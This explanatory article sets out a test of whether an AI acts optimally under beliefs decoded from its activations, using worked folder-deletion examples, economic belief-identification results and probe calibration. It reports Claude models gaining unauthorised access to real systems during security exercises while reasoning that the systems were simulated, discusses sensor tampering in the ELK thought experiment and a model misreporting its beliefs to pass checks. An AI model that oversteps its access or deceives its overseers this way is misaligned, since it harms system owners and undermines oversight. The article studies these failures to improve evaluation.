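# Testing whether an AI's actions are optimal under beliefs decoded from its activations

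## What does it mean to judge an AI's action by its own beliefs?

The decoded-belief test is a proposed check on whether an AI system is serving its principal, the person or group it is supposed to work for. A tester decodes the system's beliefs about its situation from the numbers inside its neural network, then checks whether the action it took would be the best one for the principal if those beliefs were true. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to free space on a laptop. The assistant deletes a folder that it believes nobody uses any more, but the folder held the only copy of the user's tax records.

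In August 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, to back up a computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. By the developer's account, the model mistook the whole profile folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and deleted it. The story rests on one Reddit post, but the model seems to have made an honest mistake about what the folder was. However, an assistant that knew what the folder was and did not care could have issued the same command.

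### Three standards

Deleting the tax records was bad judged by its outcome. Judged by the evidence available to the assistant, it might have been reasonable if the computer's log showed that nobody had opened the folder for three years, but it was careless if the log showed that someone had opened it the day before. The decoded-belief test uses a third standard. It asks whether deleting the records was best for the user given what the assistant actually believed, regardless of the outcome or whether the evidence supported that belief.

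The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" in a passage that *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes and examines. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that what the evidence gives us decisive reason to believe is true, and in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that what we do believe is true. In the magazine's example, someone snatches candy from a baby for fun, not knowing that the candy is poisoned. The act saves the child's life but is still open to criticism. Similarly, an AI assistant might believe a folder is precious and delete it anyway to finish sooner, when the folder in fact contains only a virus. An evaluation that scored only results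 would give the assistant full marks, even though the deletion was wrong in the belief-relative sense.

Parfit also described a fourth sense of "wrong", in which an act is wrong when the agent believes it is wrong. The decoded-belief test doesn't use this sense. It judges an action by the principal's values and the assistant's beliefs about the facts, so an assistant that sincerely believes people keep too many files gets no credit for acting on that belief.

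The Philosophers' Magazine considers replacing Parfit's many senses of "wrong" with a single one, judged "given only" a particular set of facts, but finds that phrase hard to make sense of. For example, whether someone ought to keep a promise, given only that they made it, depends on the further fact of whether they made it freely. This doubt applies to all such standards, including those for AI. "Given only that the assistant believed the folder was unused" leaves open whether it also believed that the user had forbidden all deletions. If it did, a check that decodes only the first belief would judge the action by different beliefs from those the assistant held.

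### Trying to do what the operator wants

The belief-relative standard matters in AI safety because an influential definition of alignment uses a similar one. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He gave the same definition on the podcast AXRP in 2021, calling it "intent alignment".

The definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability. Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. If that person misunderstood an instruction or failed to see that an action had a bad side effect, we would not conclude that they were working against us. Better information would make them a better assistant but no more aligned. By this definition, the assistant that deleted the tax records because it sincerely believed they were junk was aligned but made a mistake.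 The records are still lost, though, and checking an AI's motives does not prevent damage it does out of ignorance.

This tolerance also covers mistakes about the operator. In another of Christiano's examples, an AI buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned, but the purchase would fail a test that scored it by the operator's actual preference. Anyone applying the decoded-belief test therefore has to decide whether to excuse mistaken beliefs about what the operator wants.

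Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, and the word "trying" is a large part of the reason. We can't simply infer a system's motive from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be odd to say that people are therefore trying to maximise it. The decoded-belief test offers a measurable proxy for "trying", because someone who is trying to serve you will tend to pick the action they believe is best for you. The proxy is imperfect, since a system can also pick that action for its own reasons.

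### Putting numbers on a belief

When an agent is only fairly sure of its beliefs, we can't judge its action by supposing that they are true. We need its credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. For example, an assistant with a credence of 0.9 that the folder is unused leaves a 0.1 chance that somebody needs it. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent assigns to it.

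Say that the freed space is worth 1 unit to the user, that losing the records would cost 50, and that leaving the folder alone is worth 0. With a credence of 0.99 that the folder is unused, deleting it has an expected utility of

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49,

which beats leaving it alone. With a credence of 0.9 the same sum gives 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, and the assistant should have kept its hands off, even though it still thought that the folder was probably junk. The tipping point is 50/51, or about 0.98. "It believed the folder was unused" is therefore an incomplete excuse. How firmly it believed this, and how much the user stood to lose, decide whether the excuse holds.

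### Why behaviour leaves the question open

Someone who sees only the deletion has none of these numbers. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways an AI agent can arrive at a bad action: it may be wrong about the current state of the world, it may prefer a bad result, or it may have the right information and suitable preferences but fail to turn them into the right choice. These failures need different remedies, even though the resulting behaviour can look much the same.

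More examples would not resolve the ambiguity between belief and aim. Suppose a second assistant thinks there is an even chance that the folder is in use, and values the freed space at 1.98 and the user's loss at only 1. Its sum is 0.5 × 1.98 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.49, exactly the same as the first assistant's, although the first is nearly certain that the folder is unused and gives the loss of the records fifty times the weight of the gain in space. If all the second assistant's values are the first's multiplied by 1.98 where the folder is unused and by 0.02 where it is needed, the two will agree about every other gamble on the folder as well. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) states the general result that ordinary choices cannot identify an agent's beliefs when the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world.

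Economists have faced this problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring people's preferences and beliefs from their behaviour. In a world with two situations and two possible actions in each, a complete record of behaviour contains 2 independent numbers, while Rawat and Rust count 11 for the preferences and beliefs behind it. Researchers usually assume either the preferences or the beliefs and solve for the other. For example, they have inferred what professional tennis players believe about the effects of their serves, using the reasonable assumption that the server wants to win the game. We could infer the assistant's beliefs from its choices in the same way if we could assume that it wanted what its user wanted, but that assumption is in doubt.

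We also cannot assume that the assistant reasons well from its beliefs to its actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that we cannot infer an agent's values from its behaviour without assuming something about how it plans, and that observing it in many more tasks may not help.

Behaviour can still be informative. Rawat and Rust also report a proof that choices can reveal an agent's rewards, up to a constant, if the agent is observed in two environments that work differently enough. More simply, one could tell the assistant that the folder is in use and see whether it still deletes the folder. That experiment is informative to the extent that the assistant believes what it is told, so interpreting the result still requires knowing something about its beliefs.

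### The assistant's own account

An AI's statements about its beliefs may not show what it actually believes. Several of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed this to a false belief, because the models had regularly written in their reasoning that the systems were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs solely on what Claude said it believed.

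Investigators took the outputs that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had seen during its exercise and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the exercise had clearly done so about 1% of the time. Investigators also reran parts of the exercise with plainer signs that the system was real. At one point, this raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change what it did next. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live made the model mostly stand down. When a follow-up question was labelled as a private note, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise.

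Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. This doesn't fit neatly under either "false belief" or "bad aim", because the drive to finish the task may have shaped the belief. An assistant that convinces itself of a convenient belief and then acts well given that belief would pass the belief-relative standard, so we need the evidence-relative standard to identify what went wrong.

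There are general reasons to expect a model's self-reports to be unreliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that developers train language models to produce fluent, knowledgeable text rather than faithful reports of their own computations. The models may answer inconsistently when a question is reworded, and express confidence in wrong explanations. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) counts a self-report as introspection only if it is accurate and the fact it describes helped to cause it. A self-report could be accurate by luck, or because the model had separately learned what similar models tend to do.

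Self-reports can still be informative, though. In an experiment from the same paper, the match between a model's descriptions of its decisions and its actual decisions rose sharply during training, to 0.83, even though the model wasn't explicitly trained in self-report. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

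### Looking inside

The remaining place to look is the network itself. As a neural network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which carry information about the input that may never reach the output. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. Just before the assistant issues its deletion command, a probe might give a probability of 0.99 that the folder is unused. By the sum above, deleting would then be the better choice, and the loss of the tax records would look like an honest mistake. If the probe gave 0.6, deleting would have an expected utility of 0.6 − 20 = −19.4, and a belief that the folder was unused would no longer explain the choice.

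All of this assumes that the probe's output is the assistant's belief. Okcu and colleagues caution that successful decoding shows that the information is available inside the network, not that the network uses it. Evidence from activations can also be weak. Anthropic used a different tool, which turns activations into written descriptions without probabilities, on 234 steps at which Claude Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated. In 44 of them, the description contained a signal that the surroundings were real. The company regards this as inconclusive on its own, partly because the tool's descriptions can contain fabrications.

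*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known statement of the general problem of finding out what a model knows. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI has a predictor that forecasts what the security camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and it carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences tamper with the camera, so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. The predictor must, in some sense, know about the tampering to forecast that misleading picture correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted to find a way to train a "reporter", an add-on that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

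*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* identifies the obstacle that two quite different reporters can pass the same training. One translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms, while the other predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every question where people already know the truth, so training on those questions cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ exactly where the camera has fooled people. Anyone who trains a probe on human judgements about easy cases faces a version of this problem.

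Christiano and colleagues wanted the answers so that people could reject bad plans, and they deliberately asked only about facts in the outside world, not about what the AI was "trying" to do. The decoded-belief test uses the same kind of answer as a premise in judging the AI's choice. No single paper introduced this second step. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded a map of a small grid world from a model's activations and treated it as the model's belief about where things were. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) treated a probe's estimate of the relevant facts in a game as the model's internal belief, and measured how much the model's actions made use of it. Okcu and colleagues combined decoded beliefs and values in one expected-utility calculation, but they inferred the values from the model's own choices,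 whereas a test of whether an AI serves its principal would need the principal's values.

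## What would the test have to compute?

To apply the decoded-belief test to an actual decision, a tester has to work out how good each option looked given what the assistant believed, and how far the chosen option fell short of the best one. This takes five inputs:

- The options: everything the assistant could have done at that point, such as deleting the folder, asking the user about it or leaving it alone.
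- The decoded belief, q(s): the probability that a probe reads from the activations for each possible state s of the world. These probabilities add up to 1.
- The expected consequences, p(o | s, a): how likely the assistant thought outcome o was if it took action a in state s.
- The principal's utility, U(o): how good each outcome is for the user.
- A tolerance, ε: how far an action may fall short of the best option and still pass.

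The value of action a in state s is the average utility of the outcomes the assistant expected from it:

u(s, a) = Σₒ p(o | s, a) U(o),

where Σₒ means "add up over all outcomes o". The assistant was not sure which state it was in, so we average again, this time over the decoded belief:

EU(a) = Σₛ q(s) u(s, a).

If the assistant chose action a*, its belief-action gap is

R = maxₐ EU(a) − EU(a*),

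which is the expected utility of the best option minus that of the chosen one. The action passes if R ≤ ε.

### The folder again

Suppose deleting the folder is worth +10 to the user if it is unused and −100 if it is needed, while leaving it alone is worth 0 either way. This time the assistant can also ask first, but the interruption subtracts 2 from the value to the user. Once the user has answered, the assistant deletes an unused folder (10 − 2 = +8) and keeps a needed one (0 − 2 = −2). A probe decodes the assistant's credence that the folder is unused as 0.95.

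| Option | Folder unused | Folder needed | Expected utility at q(unused) = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | +10 | −100 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 |
| Ask first | +8 | −2 | 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 2 = 7.5 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting is better than doing nothing but worse than asking, so an assistant that deletes the folder has R = 7.5 − 4.5 = 3. It fails the test at any tolerance below 3, even if the folder was in fact unused.

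For a credence q, deleting is worth 110q − 100 and asking is worth 10q − 2. The two are equal at q = 0.98. An assistant with a credence of 0.99 would score 8.9 for deleting and 7.9 for asking, so it should delete.

### Separating ignorance from fault

R is one part of a larger quantity. Okcu and colleagues begin with the regret of an action in a known state, which is the value of the best action in that state minus the value of the action taken. Deleting has a regret of 0 if the folder is unused. If the folder is needed, the best action is to leave it alone, so deleting has a regret of 100. Averaging over the decoded belief gives the expected regret:

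Δ = Σₛ q(s) maxₐ u(s, a) − EU(a*).

For the deletion at 0.95, this is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. An assistant that was going to learn the true state before choosing could expect 9.5, because it would delete and get 10 in 95% of cases and get 0 in the rest.

No assistant that is unsure of the state can count on 9.5, because it has to pick one action for both states. The most it can expect is maxₐ EU(a), which is 7.5 here. Adding and subtracting this number splits the regret in two:

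Δ = [maxₐ EU(a) − EU(a*)] + [Σₛ q(s) maxₐ u(s, a) − maxₐ EU(a)] = R + I.

Neither bracket can be negative. The first is the belief-action gap, R = 7.5 − 4.5 = 3. The second is the value of perfect information, I = 9.5 − 7.5 = 2, which is how much the best achievable expected payoff would rise if the AI learned the true state before acting.

Only R counts against the assistant, because the chosen action a* does not appear in I. An assistant that correctly asked at 0.95 would have R = 0 but an expected regret of 2. If we demanded zero expected regret, we would fault it for not being omniscient.

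An assistant deserves blame for acting in ignorance when it could easily have found out, and R includes that blame as long as finding out is on the list of options. With "ask first" on the list, R = 3 and I = 2. If we remove it, the best single action at 0.95 is to delete, so R = 0 and I = 5. The total is still 5, but 3 units of fault are now counted as ignorance. A tester who forgets an option can therefore clear an assistant that should have failed, while adding an option the assistant did not know it had would blame it unfairly. The assistant may also have passed up a chance to look at the folder's access log several steps earlier, so the tester should check those steps too.

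The value of perfect information, I, is different from uncertainty. Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a belief is, is 1 bit at a credence of 0.5 and only 0.29 bits at 0.95. But I is 2 at both, because asking is the best option at both and yields 2 less than the ideal action whichever state is true. Okcu and colleagues therefore report entropy and I separately. The split also matters in practice. On one set of decisions in their experiment, Δ fell only from 0.700 to 0.670 after the model reasoned, while R fell from 0.316 to 0.199.

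### Filling in the inputs

The state that matters is often a combination of several facts, each with its own probe. Okcu and colleagues decode an agent's position, whether it holds a key and whether a door is open. They multiply the three probabilities, discard impossible combinations and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Apart from ruling out those combinations, this method treats the facts as independent, and the model might not. Suppose deleting a folder does harm only if the folder is needed and has no backup, and the probes give each of these a probability of 0.1. Multiplying gives a 0.01 chance of harm, which is below the 0.02 at which asking becomes the better choice, so deleting is justified. But if the model thinks the needed folders are exactly the ones without backups, the chance of harm is 0.1 and asking is better.

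The test needs a separate input for consequences because knowing what the assistant believed about the folder does not tell us what it thought deletion would do. An assistant that was sure the folder was needed might have deleted it because it believed the files would go to a recycle bin. Okcu and colleagues could take consequences from the rules of their grid world, where each move has one fixed result. If the model had misunderstood those rules, the error would have shown up in R as a bad choice.

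We can't rely on past behaviour to work out what consequences an AI expects from its actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments, 0 and 1, work for its usual patients. It then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two accounts of how the disease works fit all the earlier data equally well. On one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. On the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Someone who knew the AI's goal and had watched all its past decisions still couldn't tell which treatment it expected to work better for the new patients.

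Experimenters can sometimes state the utility, as in a game prompt from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that lists the points for every pair of moves. For a real user, the tester has to choose a utility function. In either case, R depends only on differences between options within the same state. Adding 1,000 to the value of every option when the folder is unused would not change any verdict. Doubling all the utilities would double R, so a tolerance for R has to be set for a particular utility scale.

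### How much tolerance?

The test needs some tolerance even with perfect inputs. Two routes through a maze may be equally short, and an agent should pass whichever it takes. Near-ties are harder to handle because the effect of a given tolerance depends on the stakes. At credences between 0.2 and 0.98, deleting the folder has a gap of 98 − 100q, so each percentage point of credence is worth 1 unit of utility. Setting ε = 1 lowers the credence needed for deletion from 0.98 to 0.97. If the lost records were worth 1,000 instead of 100, each percentage point would be worth 10 units, and the same tolerance would lower the required credence by only a tenth of a point. It seems best to set the tolerance after working out the stakes, and to make it large enough to cover the probe's likely error.

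Language models also usually choose their outputs partly at random. The softmax rule, which Rawat and Rust derive in their survey, is a standard way to describe an agent that mostly picks the better option. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(EU(a)/σ), where a larger σ means noisier choices. With σ = 1 and a credence of 0.95, an assistant following this rule with the user's own utilities would delete the folder in about 5% of runs. One deletion is therefore weak evidence about what the assistant generally does. Rerunning the assistant many times from the same point and averaging R would be more informative. The average would be about 0.15 for the noisy assistant and 3 for one that deleted the folder every time.

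### Why not work out the belief from the choice?

If we know that the assistant maximises the user's utility and it deletes the folder, we can infer only that its credence is at least 0.98. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) describes the same difficulty in experiments where people choose between two cages. When their choices contain no noise, a continuum of beliefs fits the same pattern of decisions. If we don't know the assistant's utility, we can't infer even a lower limit on its credence, because at a credence of 0.95, any assistant that counts the loss of the records as less than 40 would still prefer deleting to asking.

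The economist Charles Manski gives a neat example of how beliefs and values can hide behind the same choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that people value fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, considers proposers with two possible aims and three possible beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. With $100 to divide, they would make these offers:

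| Believed chance of acceptance | Wants only their own money | Cares equally about both players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer $50, an even split. An observer who sees only this offer can't tell whether the proposer is fair or selfish but worried about being turned down. If the observer also knows that the proposer has the first belief, they can conclude that the proposer is fair, because a selfish one would have offered $25. If the proposer has the second belief, the observer still can't tell, since both kinds of proposer offer $50.

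So measuring beliefs helps a tester find bad aims only where different aims make different actions optimal. In the folder case, a credence of 0.999 justifies deletion both for an assistant that cares about the user's records and for one that gives them no weight. At 0.95 the two should act differently, so the tester would learn far more from that case.

Manski concluded that economists should stop relying on choice data alone and ask people for their subjective probabilities. The decoded-belief test uses the same strategy, with a probe instead of a survey question. Other methods get more information from the choices themselves. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people who share the same goals but have different beliefs, so they choose differently when comparing short stretches of behaviour. It recovers the same goals from both people's choices.

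Knowing an agent's beliefs is not enough to separate what it values from how well it plans. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, preferring simple explanations does not separate them either. The decoded-belief test avoids this problem by using the principal's utility, but a large R could then mean either that the assistant had the wrong aim or that it reasoned badly.

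### Checking a measured belief without a utility function

A measured belief can be tested against an agent's choices even if nobody knows what the agent values. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition and separately asked them to diagnose the patient or defer. They then tested two conditions. First, the stated probability should reflect all the information about the patient's condition that affected the model's decision. Among patients given a 30% chance of heart disease, for example, those whom the model diagnosed with the disease should be no more likely to have it than the others. If they are more likely to have it, the decision used information that the stated probability left out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that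 are relatively better if the patient has the condition.

The researchers tested four model configurations on four diagnostic tasks. All 16 combinations violated the first condition, often only slightly. Knowing the model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Only one combination clearly violated the second condition.

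These models stated their beliefs in words, but the method works for beliefs obtained in any way, so a tester could run both checks on a probe's output before using it as q(s). Passing would be weak evidence that the model holds the belief. Yamin and colleagues regard a pass as closer to a failure to falsify than to proof, and a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. They also warn that researchers train many probes on labelled examples, which brings in outside information and makes it harder to treat the output as the model's own belief.

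They had to make one assumption about utility, that it depends on the action and the true state but not on the text the model read. Without this assumption, any behaviour would count as rational, because we could say that the model likes to do whatever it did in response to that text. The decoded-belief test needs a similar restriction, because a tester who adjusted the user's utility after seeing the action could make almost any action pass.

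### "No improving action switches"

Economists have a close relative of the decoded-belief test that starts from known utilities and does not measure beliefs at all. An observer records many decisions, noting each time what the agent did and what the true state was. Let P(a, s) be the share of cases in which the agent took action a in state s. The agent satisfies the "no improving action switches" condition if, for every action a that it takes and every alternative b,

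Σₛ P(a, s) u(s, a) ≥ Σₛ P(a, s) u(s, b).

The condition is that replacing every instance of one action with some other action would never have raised total utility. Suppose an assistant deleted 100 folders, of which 96 were unused and 4 were needed. Its deletions were worth 96 × 10 − 4 × 100 = 560. Asking each time would have been worth 96 × 8 − 4 × 2 = 760, so the assistant violates the condition. With 99 unused folders and 1 needed, deleting would have been worth 890 and asking 790.

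Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, proved that this condition holds if and only if the behaviour could have come from someone who maximised expected utility given some private information that we can't see. Caplin and Martin (2015) call it the observable signature of an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. Dividing both sides of the inequality by the overall frequency of action a gives the decoded-belief test's requirement that R = 0, but with q(s) replaced by the actual frequency of each state among the cases where the agent took that action.

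An agent can make many mistakes and still satisfy the condition. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. At the lowest reward, they were wrong about a third of the time. But each answer was right more often than not when they gave it, so switching to the other answer every time would have made them worse off.

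In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) applied the same condition to a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The utility was known because the researchers chose the loss function, which is the penalty for errors that the network learns to minimise. They trained versions with different extra penalties for missed pneumonia, and these networks came very close to satisfying the condition. We shouldn't read a network's reported confidence as its belief, because a network that minimises its expected loss with 99% of the weight on pneumonia cases should report 0.99 when the actual chance of pneumonia is 0.5. Anyone who knows the loss function can calculate the probability from the reported score.

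Instead of measuring beliefs, the economists' condition makes a strong assumption called rational expectations, which is that the agent understands how its perceptions relate to the actual consequences of its choices. Caplin and Martin say an assumption like this is needed because otherwise some distorted view of reality could explain any pattern of behaviour. Manski finds rational expectations implausible in many situations because people face the same difficulties as economists in learning the true probabilities.

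For an AI system, the assumption would rule out false belief as an excuse for a bad action, and the decoded-belief test is meant to check that excuse. Consider again the assistant that deleted 100 folders, 4 of them needed. If its credence that the folder was unused was 0.99 each time, it was persistently overconfident, which violates the economists' condition. But each deletion was the best choice given that belief, so R = 0 throughout and the assistant passes the decoded-belief test.

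The two can also disagree in the other direction. Caplin, Martin and Marx point out that an outside observer can test only whether the agent would do better by switching from one action to another in every case, because the data do not show what the agent knew in each one. Suppose an assistant deletes 1,000 folders, 990 with a credence of 0.995 that the folder is unused and 10 with a credence of only 0.5. If its credences are accurate, about 10 of the 1,000 folders were needed. At that rate, deleting all 1,000 beats asking about all 1,000, so the assistant satisfies the condition. But each of the 10 deletions made at a credence of 0.5 had an expected utility of −45, which is 48 less than the 3 from asking. Identifying those 10 deletions requires a separate credence for each folder.

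## How are beliefs read from activations, and how often is the reading wrong?

The decoded-belief test needs a probe that turns activations into probabilities, such as 0.95 that the folder is unused. Probes are often almost perfect on situations like those in their training data, but the same probes sometimes do no better than chance on unfamiliar ones.

### Training a probe

To build a probe for the folder case, a tester needs many descriptions of folders that are clearly unused or clearly in use, say 500 of each. The tester runs the model on each description and records the activations.

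A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token, so the tester has to choose which layer and token to read. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) read the final token of each statement, where the model can have combined information from the whole statement. They trained a separate probe at every layer and found that the best layer depends on the subject. Probes could distinguish true from false statements about cities in early layers, but could distinguish those about arithmetic only in much later layers.

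The simplest kind of probe is a weighted sum. Poulis and colleagues take the activations, subtract the average over all training examples to get h, and compute

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where w·h means multiplying each number in h by its own weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts the weights until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, so researchers call this a linear probe and its direction a "truth direction". Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, also used small neural networks as probes, which can find patterns that a weighted sum misses.

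The tester then tries the probe on examples it was not trained on. Poulis and colleagues train on 70% of their statements and test on the other 30%. Related examples should stay on the same side of this split. Otherwise a probe trained on one description of the tax folder might detect the same folder in a second description and repeat the answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) avoided this in the lie-detection experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by keeping all conversations about the same statement together.

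Most studies report AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher number than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false statements above true ones.

### From a score to a credence

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases. A probe that gave every unused folder 0.52 and every other folder 0.51 would have a perfect AUROC, but nobody could use its outputs as credences. The decoded-belief test depends on the actual values, because in the folder example the assistant should delete the folder if its credence that the folder is unused is 0.99, but ask if it is 0.95.

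The usual remedy is to calibrate the probe's scores. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calibrates its truth probes with *Platt scaling*, which fits two numbers, a and b, so that 1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b))) matches how often cases with raw score x are true. Among cases that get 0.95 after scaling, about 95% should be true.

A probe's output also depends on the share of true cases in its training data, which researchers usually set to half. If a probe trained this way gives a probability of 0.9 that a folder is unused, the odds are 9 to 1. But if 95% of the folders on the user's laptop are unused, the starting odds are 19 to 1 instead of even, and the same activations imply odds of 171 to 1, or a probability of 0.994. The assistant should have asked before deleting the folder if the probability was 0.9, but was right to delete it if the probability was 0.994.

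Platt scaling fits the probe to the facts rather than to the model's beliefs. The overconfident assistant deleted 100 folders, each with a credence of 0.99 that the folder was not needed, but 4 of them were. A probe calibrated on those folders would output about 0.96, which matches the share that were not needed but understates the assistant's credence. Deletions that were justified by the assistant's own beliefs would then look like failures. Calibrating the probe to those beliefs would require a separate record of the model's credences, which nobody has.

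Researchers can try to choose labels that reflect what the model thinks. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly when it had no reason to lie, which they took as evidence that it believed the right answer. But this removes every question on which the model is honestly mistaken, and those are the cases the decoded-belief test is meant for. A tester could instead label each case with the answer the model gives when it has no reason to lie, whether right or wrong. Any unreliability in those answers would then carry over to the probe.

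### Probes without labels

Labels also come from people, so a probe may learn to predict human judgement, like the second "reporter" in the diamond vault. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that doesn't need labels.

The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

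1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations.
3. Use a probe to turn the two sets of activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each answer is true.
4. Adjust the probe to minimise (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², averaged over all questions.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Every "Yes" version ends in the same word, so the probe could detect that word instead of knowledge. To remove this feature, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" version, does the same for "No", and rescales both. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after this step may not be knowledge.

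Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition. For example, a probe meant to detect whether a model believes anyone uses a folder could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" whenever the folder contains photos, and do the reverse for every other folder. Its loss would be zero, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and each is either 0 or 1, even though it tracks only the folder's contents. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found settings where unsupervised methods picked up some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect future unsupervised methods to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows. An assistant may likewise have to represent both its user's beliefs about a folder and its own.

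In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann took earlier probes that had been trained with labels and tested them on negated versions of their training statements. The probes failed. A probe that has learned to recognise truth should handle "Paris is not in Australia" as well as "Paris is in France".

Later work narrowed this criticism. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. Probes from layers 4 to 10 misclassified almost all the negated statements, which would happen if they had learned something like "this city and this country go together". Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. Haller and colleagues trained and tested small neural-network probes on negated statements and found no loss of accuracy. The activations therefore contained the information, but the earlier probes had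 learned the wrong feature. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe.

### Is the probe doing the inference itself?

Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just read. If the model reads that the user last opened a folder three years ago, a probe can learn that old dates go with unused folders. The probe would then give the right answer even if the model had never computed whether the folder was in use.

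One check is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks* (2019). The tester randomly assigns a meaningless label to each item, for example by calling some folder names "red" and others "blue", and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which names are red. If it predicts these labels nearly as well as it predicts whether a folder is used, its accuracy on the real question is weak evidence about the model. Larger probes can memorise more, which is one reason to prefer simple ones.

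A second check is to see how well a probe does when trained on the raw input instead of the activations. Goyal and colleagues did this with four language models instructed either to tell the truth or to lie about simple facts. Their text-only probe received just a compressed count of the tokens in the question and reply, without the instructions. Its AUROC still ranged from 0.78 on Mistral 24B to 0.91 on Gemma 27B. Full access to the activations added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma, so most of the improvement over guessing in Gemma's score of 0.99 could be achieved from the text alone.

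More training examples can partly make up for a lack of activations. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without activations averaged 0.90, while one trained on 100 transcripts with a single layer of activations averaged 0.92. A tester should therefore train the baseline on as much data as the probe.

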